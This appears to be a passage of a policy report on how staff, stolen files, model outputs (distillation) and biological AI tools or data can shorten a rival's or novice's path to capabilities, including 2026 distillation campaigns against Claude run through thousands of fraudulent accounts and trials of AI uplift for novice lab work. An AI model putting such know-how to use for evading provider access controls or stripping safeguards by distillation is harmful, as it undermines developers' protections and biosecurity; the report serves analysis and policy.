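People who have trained large models can save a recipient some of that trial and error. Cottier estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more, including finding faults during training. With a total compute budget of about $10 million, a team of four with that experience could probably have replicated GPT-3. He thought that with only $2 million, the job would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, because the budget would have allowed so few mistakes.

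His interviews suggest how expensive those mistakes might be. One researcher at an AI company said that a team learning from scratch could need ten times as much compute for its preliminary work as for the final run. EleutherAI had already trained smaller models, and it used only about half as much on preliminary work as on the final run of GPT-NeoX-20B. Applied to the $1.7 million cost of Meta's final run, the two ratios give these totals:

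> inexperienced team: 1.7 × (1 + 10) = about $19 million
>
> experienced team: 1.7 × (1 + 0.5) = about $2.6 million

The real gap is probably smaller, because the first ratio was an offhand upper guess and one of EleutherAI's leading contributors said the group had probably been a bit lucky. The gap is still much larger than the saving from published settings, which Cottier estimated at about 8% of the compute cost of a replication.

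Documents can't fully replace this experience, partly because no two companies have the same equipment. Another researcher told Cottier that developers have to design their training around the constraints of their own company's hardware. A paper or a configuration file describes what worked on somebody else's machines. Someone who helped to write it is more likely to know which parts to change, just as the physicists with working lasers knew that roughly shaped electrodes would work.

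In the best-known move of this kind, several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A commenter on Cottier's study guessed that the new company had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of 2021, about six months after it started, which would be much sooner than Meta did. Even if the guess is correct, it doesn't isolate the value of the founders' practical skill, because they also knew the design in detail and were able to raise money.

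DeepMind's record is less clear. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. He told Cottier that colleagues had started building larger language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push". He didn't claim to have brought the idea with him, so his account doesn't establish that his arrival prompted the work. It mainly shows that DeepMind had started on the work that led to Gopher before GPT-3 was published, so the whole effort took longer than the seven months that followed.

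How much knowledge one employee can take to a rival also depends on how a company divides its work. At the higher levels of security that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would see only the projects they needed, and few would know a whole training recipe. A rival would then have to hire several people from different teams to learn what one well-informed employee could tell it today.

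Some employees take files as well as experience. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Justice Department argued that he had copied confidential files while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files dealt with the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. Ding evidently thought knowledge of how to build and run that infrastructure was worth the risk, though his choice must also have depended on what he could access as an employee. The verdict establishes that he took the files, but it does not show whether they helped anyone build a model sooner.

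## How much can be gained from a model's outputs alone?

Linwei Ding had to work at Google to copy its files, but customers can get a model's answers by paying for them. They can save these answers and use them for distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small model (the student) could learn from labels produced by a larger one (the teacher). In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described a version that trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible answers. In 2019, DistilBERT, a student 40% smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, achieved 97% of its performance. An outsider usually gets only the teacher's words, not its probabilities. Developers today collect a stronger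 model's text and train their own model to predict it, a practice that AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes would be better described as "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

### From a prompt to a trained student

A developer starts by choosing prompts, which have to cover the skill it wants the student model to learn. A student that has seen only algebra solutions won't learn much about finding bugs in software. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher model, saves the responses and discards the bad ones. To identify these, it can compare final answers with known solutions in maths, or run the code against tests in programming. It then trains the student on the remaining responses, usually by fine-tuning an existing base model.

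During this training, the student predicts the teacher's response one token at a time, and the software adds up how far off it was:

> error = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. The software adjusts the student's weights to shrink the total, which makes the student more likely to produce responses like the teacher's.

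A student model can learn much more this way from a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, than from a final answer. In the AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, each answer is a single number. A student model trained only on that number has a few tokens to imitate, and its developer could have found the number in an answer key. On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A trace can show which approaches failed, where the model caught a mistake and how it recovered. Learning from a trace is a bit like watching a practitioner at work, which the British laser builders needed and couldn't get from papers. For this reason, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer show customers the full traces.

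Traces also spare the student's developer the compute-intensive search for good solutions that reinforcement learning requires, including all the failed attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and similar techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

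### Traces against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's researchers compared the two routes using copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on 800,000 selected samples generated with R1. They trained another without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems.

| Test | Copy trained on R1's outputs | Copy trained by reinforcement learning | R1 itself |
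|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 72.6% | 47.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 65.9% |

The reinforcement-learning run doesn't seem to have been botched, because the resulting model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model of the same size. So a developer with a mid-sized base model would have gained considerably more by training it on a strong model's traces than by applying DeepSeek's training recipe to it.

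But whether outputs or methods help more depends on what the recipient already has, as it did with Bucy's keystone machines. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on its own base model, which has 671 billion weights, and the result scored 77.9% on AIME, higher than the 32-billion-weight student. A company with a base model that large, and the compute to train it further, could have done better with the recipe than the student did with the traces.

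The experiment also doesn't measure how many months a recipient would save, and it leaves out the cost of making the teacher model. DeepSeek owned R1 and could collect complete traces, which a customer of a closed model normally can't.

The students' results depended heavily on their base models. With the same 800,000 samples, a student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 14 billion scored 69.7%. Even the smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at this competition maths, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but it was worse than GPT-4o at science and programming. It scored 33.8% on the science questions to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and its programming score was about half of GPT-4o's.

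These are DeepSeek's own figures. Hindustan Times describes a study published in July 2026 in which a small model trained on 800,000 of R1's examples also improved, from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular maths test.

### Copying style and copying ability

Researchers used to be much more sceptical of imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The models picked up its style and followed instructions better, but they improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing this gap, so they overrated the models. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the finished product's behaviour without paying people to write training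 examples.

R1's students had several advantages over those imitators. They started from stronger base models and learned from long traces, many of them in subjects where a developer can check the answers. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered most. The later results are still consistent with the earlier finding about facts. R1's outputs closed about 78% of the gap between the reinforcement-learning copy and R1 itself on AIME, but only 43% on the science questions, which require more knowledge.

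Chinese companies now routinely use distillation, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation can preserve selected skills of a leading model in smaller models that are cheaper to run, but it can't reproduce everything the leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing.

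### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of doing this through fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told American lawmakers about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba (described in Lawfare). It published more figures in September (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

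| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
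| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

All of these are Anthropic's figures. The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

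OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee in February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported theft from its systems that month without naming anyone. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when Mint published *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* later that month. American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September.

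The largest campaign involved nearly 190 times as many exchanges as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. An exchange isn't the same as a training example, so this comparison probably overstates how productive the campaigns were. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Chinese students and professors also use unauthorised accounts just to get access to a good model. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks the idea that all such accounts serve distillation is probably overblown.

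But developers can do more with outputs than imitate them. Anthropic describes companies using Claude to grade their models' answers, write practice tasks and help build training software. A good grader helps a developer run its own reinforcement learning, so the developer may gain more than the answers it collected.

### How much did the outputs contribute?

Anthropic claimed in February that the accused companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company acknowledged it couldn't precisely quantify them. In September Anthropic added that its own research had found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it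 gave no figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

Lambert has been one of the main sceptics. According to a reader's summary of his response to the February accusations, he considered the effect on Chinese developers real but mixed, and DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. His judgement about DeepSeek was reasonable at the time, since 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of the samples DeepSeek used for its own student models. It looks out of date now that Anthropic has reported 12.1 million exchanges for two weeks in July.

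The argument became more heated that month, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by copying Anthropic's Fable model, but he offered no specific evidence. According to Dir.bg's *Разследване*, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it within two weeks. Lambert said that getting close to the best models now takes sophisticated reinforcement learning and a lot of compute.

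Hancock's point counts strongly against Fable as the main source, but it doesn't rule out help from earlier models. In February, months before Fable came out, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. The later campaign described in Anthropic's September report targeted Opus, a different line of Claude models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that distillation from Claude contributed to the model's improvement but thinks it is nowhere near the whole explanation. He attributes much of the improvement to the model's size.

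Comparing the models' text hasn't settled whether distillation took place. An August study described in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* found that Kimi K3's reasoning on some prompts closely resembled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

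Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in accusing Chinese firms of distillation. Both sell expensive models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and Anthropic has long supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out. Anthropic's February post used the distillation campaigns to argue for those restrictions. OpenAI was encouraging customers to distil its models through its API as recently as October 2024, and Elon Musk told a court that AI companies generally use the technique.

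This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about the effect of the exchanges, though it doesn't make its counts of them false. Hindustan Times reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% and might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. If the defences hold, the accused companies' progress over the following year will be better evidence of the effect than the exchange counts.

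### Who gains most

Outputs are probably most useful to a company that is a few months behind and already has chips, engineers and a good base model. Researchers put the gap between Chinese and American models at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that it could almost double without distillation. If so, outputs save Chinese developers a little less than three to six months. This is one expert's estimate, but few others are given in units of time.

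ByteDance provides a rough check on how much distillation helps. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other developers' models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. An executive has little reason to invent such a disadvantage. He also had strategic reasons for accepting it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that paraphrased him as saying distillation would at best let a company keep closing the gap, and that truly surpassing the leader this way would be difficult.

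A developer may be able to get past that limit by distilling first and then continuing with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers expected this to improve their students substantially, but thought advancing the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer already at the frontier has no better teacher to copy, so a rival's outputs help it little except in particular skills where the rival is stronger.

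Weights rank above outputs for anyone able to run them. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the original model and generate as many outputs as they like for training. A distiller, who has only the outputs, has to train a student model, which will usually be worse than the teacher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstated what outputs provide when he told Mint's reporters that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of American models.

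For smaller developers, a closed model's outputs matter less than they used to, because good open-weight models can serve as teachers instead. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may even be easier to distil from. A university group that wants a small reasoning model can distil from an open model or download a student model that someone else has trained, so access to Claude's answers might save it very little time.

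A novice who only wants to use a model has no reason to distil one. But if a company distils a closed model into a student model and publishes the student's weights, the novice can download them. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to such students. So outputs that at first helped only one well-equipped company can end up helping people who could never have trained a model themselves.

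## What do AI models add in biology, where laboratory skill is a barrier?

A novice who downloads a capable model can start asking it questions the same day. If the novice wants to break into a computer network, the model can do much of the work. In biology, someone still has to handle cells and liquids at a bench, and much of that skill is tacit, like the know-how British physicists needed to get their lasers working. Biology is therefore a test of whether a model can pass on know-how as well as information.

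General-purpose language models and biological AI tools may help in different ways. Developers train biological AI tools on data such as protein or gene sequences to make predictions or designs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A language model could in principle coach a complete beginner, whereas a design tool mainly helps someone who can already turn a design into an experiment.

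Early assessments of language models focused on the information they provide. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical evidence review, concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan and carry out a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. By 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and major developers had added stronger safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that those models would help novices make biological weapons.

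But most of those tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

### A trial in a working laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the team gave 153 people eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for hazardous requests.

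The trial's five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three tasks formed the "core sequence": growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples.

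Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared to 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed when the researchers counted only people who had attended almost every session, but that comparison is weaker because the people who dropped out may differ between the two groups.

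The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, which is the closest the trial came to measuring time saved. But this average counts people who never succeeded as if they had finished at the end of the study, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from anyone working faster. Participants were also working on several tasks at once. The team found no significant difference in time on the other tasks.

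The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps within the work. For 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. People with AI started more often and got further, but they rarely finished.

### How much uplift the trial leaves room for

"Uplift" means the improvement in what people can do with an AI system compared with what they can do without it. The trial team expressed it as a risk ratio, a standard medical statistic that here is a ratio of success rates:

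> risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet only

Because so few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they built after seeing the data. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So if 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that about 28% could do it with AI. The interval runs from about 15%, which would mean AI made novices less likely to succeed, to about 52%. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

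The upper end of that interval makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on a typical task unlikely for these models and these users. The result for the whole core sequence is much less informative. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the experts and experienced forecasters it surveyed predicted 12% and 27%, all higher than the novices achieved.

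The bound also applies only to models available in mid-2025. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A later model that made fewer of these mistakes could have a much larger effect, even if it didn't teach manual skills.

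The novices may not have got the most out of the models, either. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with prompts might not have helped much. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than in a real project. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain supplies, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. A novice without those advantages would face more obstacles, but a model might help with some of them, such as planning, so it's hard to say whether the measured uplift is too high or too low.

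The fixed end date also makes it hard to measure time saved. A trial that stops after eight weeks can show who had finished by then, but not whether the others needed two more weeks or would never have finished. The AI group's lead on the intermediate steps would matter a lot if they only needed more time, but very little if they would never have finished.

### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

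In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit know-how as a barrier. They think much of this supposedly tacit know-how can be broken down into specific abilities, such as obtaining materials, choosing between methods and fixing what goes wrong, and that a model can give guidance on each in words.

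Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on the internet, but he still had to make choices and solve problems that his sources didn't cover. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, reports that the two authors consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

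Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. One of the three, Llama 3.1 405B, has open weights, so its developer can't withdraw it.

The conclusion is stronger than either piece of evidence supports. The extremist is one person who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and failed seldom leave a detailed record. He also worked with chemicals rather than living material, which can die or become contaminated between steps. The conversations with the models are evidence of what a model can describe, but not of whether a beginner could follow the description.

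Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposing view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She points out that since the 1980s people have said one new technology after another would make biological weapons easy to produce. Her best example of the difficulty is a Soviet plant that received full written instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. Its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the plant.

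She thinks most tacit know-how can't be written down as a set of tips. Some skills are unconscious, so the person who has them can't describe them. Others belong to a team and are lost when the team breaks up. A model's instructions don't supply these skills, and a user without basic training can't tell which instructions are wrong.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey stop calling know-how tacit once somebody has put it into words. The length of the lead in the TEA laser would then count as tacit only until someone wrote it down, after which a model could pass it on. The two sides still disagree about how much know-how cannot be written down.

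The Soviet case suggests that a lot was left over, but it involved industrial production. A group that wanted far less might not need everything the plant needed, just as Theodore Taylor argued that terrorists could accept a cruder nuclear bomb than a state would. The plant's staff also had only documents, whereas users can put questions to a language model. That makes using a model a little more like the active relationship that Bucy's group ranked highly, except that the model's answers aren't based on watching the user work.

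The trial offers some support to each side. Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group taught themselves, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim that tacit knowledge is a barrier. But they did it without AI, so the internet had already lowered the barrier and left less for a model to add. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the skill is easier to show than to describe.

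The 5.2% success rate on the core sequence probably gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. But at least part of the trouble with assembling DNA came from incorrect information, not a lack of tacit know-how. The low rate doesn't prove that hands-on skill will keep novices out, because better information might have raised it.

She has another argument that doesn't depend on how good models become. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each with its own experts and its own ways to fail. As with a stolen bomb design, help with one stage may not make the programme finish sooner if another stage takes longer. The trial covered only early laboratory work, so even a large uplift there can't be converted directly into months saved on a whole programme.

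### Ranking the specialised tools

People who can already do the laboratory work may gain more from a specialised design tool than from a language model. There are more than a thousand such tools, so anyone who wants to restrict them has to choose which ones. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025 to help them choose.

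*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a member of the team, explains the method. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching the literature, and judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of these for full assessment, aiming for a varied set.

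They then scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on how developed and easy to get it is. They combined the two scores into one and sorted the tools into three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports how many tools are in the top two bands.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
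| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 tools in the red band (more than 60%) were open source. Several of the 13 had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might let a dangerous virus escape immunity. Such predictions also help people design vaccines, so a tool in the red band can still have good uses.

The 13 tools make up just over 1% of the 1,131 the team found. Because the team was looking for the most advanced tools, its results don't show that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, so outsiders can't check the individual judgements. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list would tell people with bad intentions where to look, but it also means that a developer might not know their tool was in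 the red band.

The index measures capability and ease of access, not time saved. To estimate time saved, the researchers would have had to specify a recipient and work out how long that recipient would take without the tool, perhaps using an older tool or ordinary experiments. Zakaria says that biological tools can compress years of experimental work, but this describes the whole class, and the score for a particular tool doesn't include an estimate in months.

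The availability of substitutes affects the ranking. If two tools make the same worrying prediction equally well, but one has five good free substitutes and the other has none, their capability scores would be the same, yet withholding the first would delay almost nobody. A tool that anyone can download also deserves a higher risk score because more people can use it, but its developer can do much less to reduce that risk by restricting the tool, because people already have copies.

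The team presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and a rough measure of capability is reasonable for that. The index's other weakness is that it dates quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites a slightly lower total of 1,107 tools, notes that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will update its assessments continuously, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools.

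A tool's rank could also change even if the tool itself doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that can operate biological tools and laboratory equipment for a user who gives instructions in ordinary language. If agents become good at this, a design tool that currently helps only experts might also help people with much less training.

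### Why data may matter more in biology

Cottier found that data had not been much of an obstacle to building models like GPT-3, since text was cheap and plentiful. In biology, data may be the main obstacle. Many biological tools need only modest computing power, and researchers often publish their code, but useful measurements of what a virus does have to come from experiments, which take money, equipment and trained people.

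In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose restricting a small part of the data before it reaches AI developers. They cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data. Both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Several members of Bloomfield and Berke's team then trained Evo 2 further on some of the missing data, and its predictions about viruses that infect people improved.

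Leaving out the data made a difference, but it gave no lasting protection while other people could still obtain the data. The same was true of filtering data for general-purpose models. The team argues that developers could release some models more openly if access to the data were controlled.

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter conditions as the expected contribution to dangerous capabilities rises.

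| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
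| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Traits that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they run their own software on the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models trained there.

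This ranking comes closer than the Global Risk Index to ranking artefacts by how much they help a recipient, because it sorts data by what it would add to a model. But the order rests mainly on expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how a virus behaves are more valuable to a model than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will fare. A good deal of sequence data is already public, and the levels will need revision if models get better at predicting from it.

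For that reason the rules would apply only to new data. They wouldn't slow down anyone working with data already online. The benefit would grow gradually as new experiments produced results that older data couldn't replace.

### The cost to open research

Biologists share data because it speeds up their work and lets others check it, and the proposal's supporters accept this. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the people who wrote the framework want most biological data to stay open. The White House is pushing to train AI on very large scientific datasets to speed up discoveries.

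Researchers have reasons to worry about access controls. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already uses committees to decide who may see individuals' genetic data. Bloomfield's team reports that these committees can take months, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. A small laboratory would also struggle to pay for a secure environment with enough computing power to train a model.

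Another objection is that scientists most need data on a dangerous virus during an outbreak, when a wait of a few weeks could do more harm than the restriction prevents. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps if officials agree early that an outbreak is significant and act quickly.

For ordinary cases, the team proposes an independent board with clear technical rules, guaranteed response times and a right of appeal, and wants the government to pay for the secure systems. These are sensible answers to the complaints about the NIH, but nobody has tried them on pathogen data. The rules would also have to apply in other countries with large biological laboratories, because a dataset published openly in one country is available everywhere.

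Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the more basic objection that, if the main obstacles to making a weapon are gaining expertise and integrating many stages of work, governments would do better to make those harder than to regulate each new technology. She favours export controls on equipment and materials, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Whatever software it has, a covert programme loses time if it has to buy incompatible parts from several suppliers or move its equipment before an inspector arrives.

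### Managed access to biological tools

Developers can also limit who uses a finished tool and how. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four risk levels. Only tools at the lowest level would be fully open to everyone. For the others, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at higher levels.

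They also describe what a user gets from each part of a tool. The code shows how the developers designed the tool, and may be enough for other scientists to judge their contribution. Code and training data together let a competent user with enough computing power build an equivalent. Code and weights, as with a language model, give the user the finished tool, which they can run without supervision.

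Withholding a model's weights does little to limit access if the code and data are public and training is cheap. Carter and Butchello accept that it can still limit access after code and data are released if training would cost too much for most people, but Zakaria says many biological tools can be built with modest resources. For those tools, developers would have to protect the data as well.

As a compromise, they prefer access through an API, where the developer can monitor use. Because this carries less risk than a download, the developer can set looser conditions and admit more people. Scientists without powerful computers might also find the tool easier to use through an API.

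Some developers already let people use their models while restricting access to the weights, partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but Google DeepMind gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research.

An API works less well for researchers who want to adapt a model or work with confidential data. Legitimacy checks can also shut out good scientists who don't belong to a well-known institution, so Carter and Butchello want criteria that work for people in varied circumstances. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) similarly notes that some of the tools and datasets a RAND report from August recommends protecting are also behind promising medical advances.

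The largest practical problem is the number of developers. A handful of companies make the leading language models, but research groups in 24 countries made the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that having so many developers makes self-regulation less likely to succeed, and that the computing power used in training may not identify the risky tools. If one careful group puts its model behind an API, another may still publish something just as capable. Managed access would probably delay recipients most where only a tool's developers hold the data it depends on, because a rival group couldn't quickly build a substitute.

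## How can the time saved be estimated?

The Global Risk Index scores biological tools on what they can do and how easy they are to get. Bucy's chart sorts 17 ways of transferring technology, from high to low. Neither estimates how much time a recipient would save. Estimating that in months is harder, because help with one task doesn't always shorten the whole project.

Managers of large projects have had a method for estimating the time saved since the late 1950s. Research on AI efficiency offers a quicker but cruder method that converts a gain in efficiency into the time a recipient would otherwise have needed to catch up. Forecasters rely more on judgement, and ask experts or write scenarios.

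### The longest path

In the earlier example, a stolen bomb design saved no time because the country was still producing its material. That example had only two parallel tasks, but real projects can have hundreds. Managers track them in a network that lists each task, how long it takes, and which tasks have to finish first. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the length of the project. A task that isn't on this path has slack, meaning it can run somewhat late without delaying the project.

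To estimate the time an artefact saves, an analyst first finds the longest path without it. The analyst then shortens or removes the tasks it helps with, allowing for the time the recipient needs to learn to use it, and finds the longest path again, which may now run through different tasks. The time saved is the difference between the total times of the two paths.

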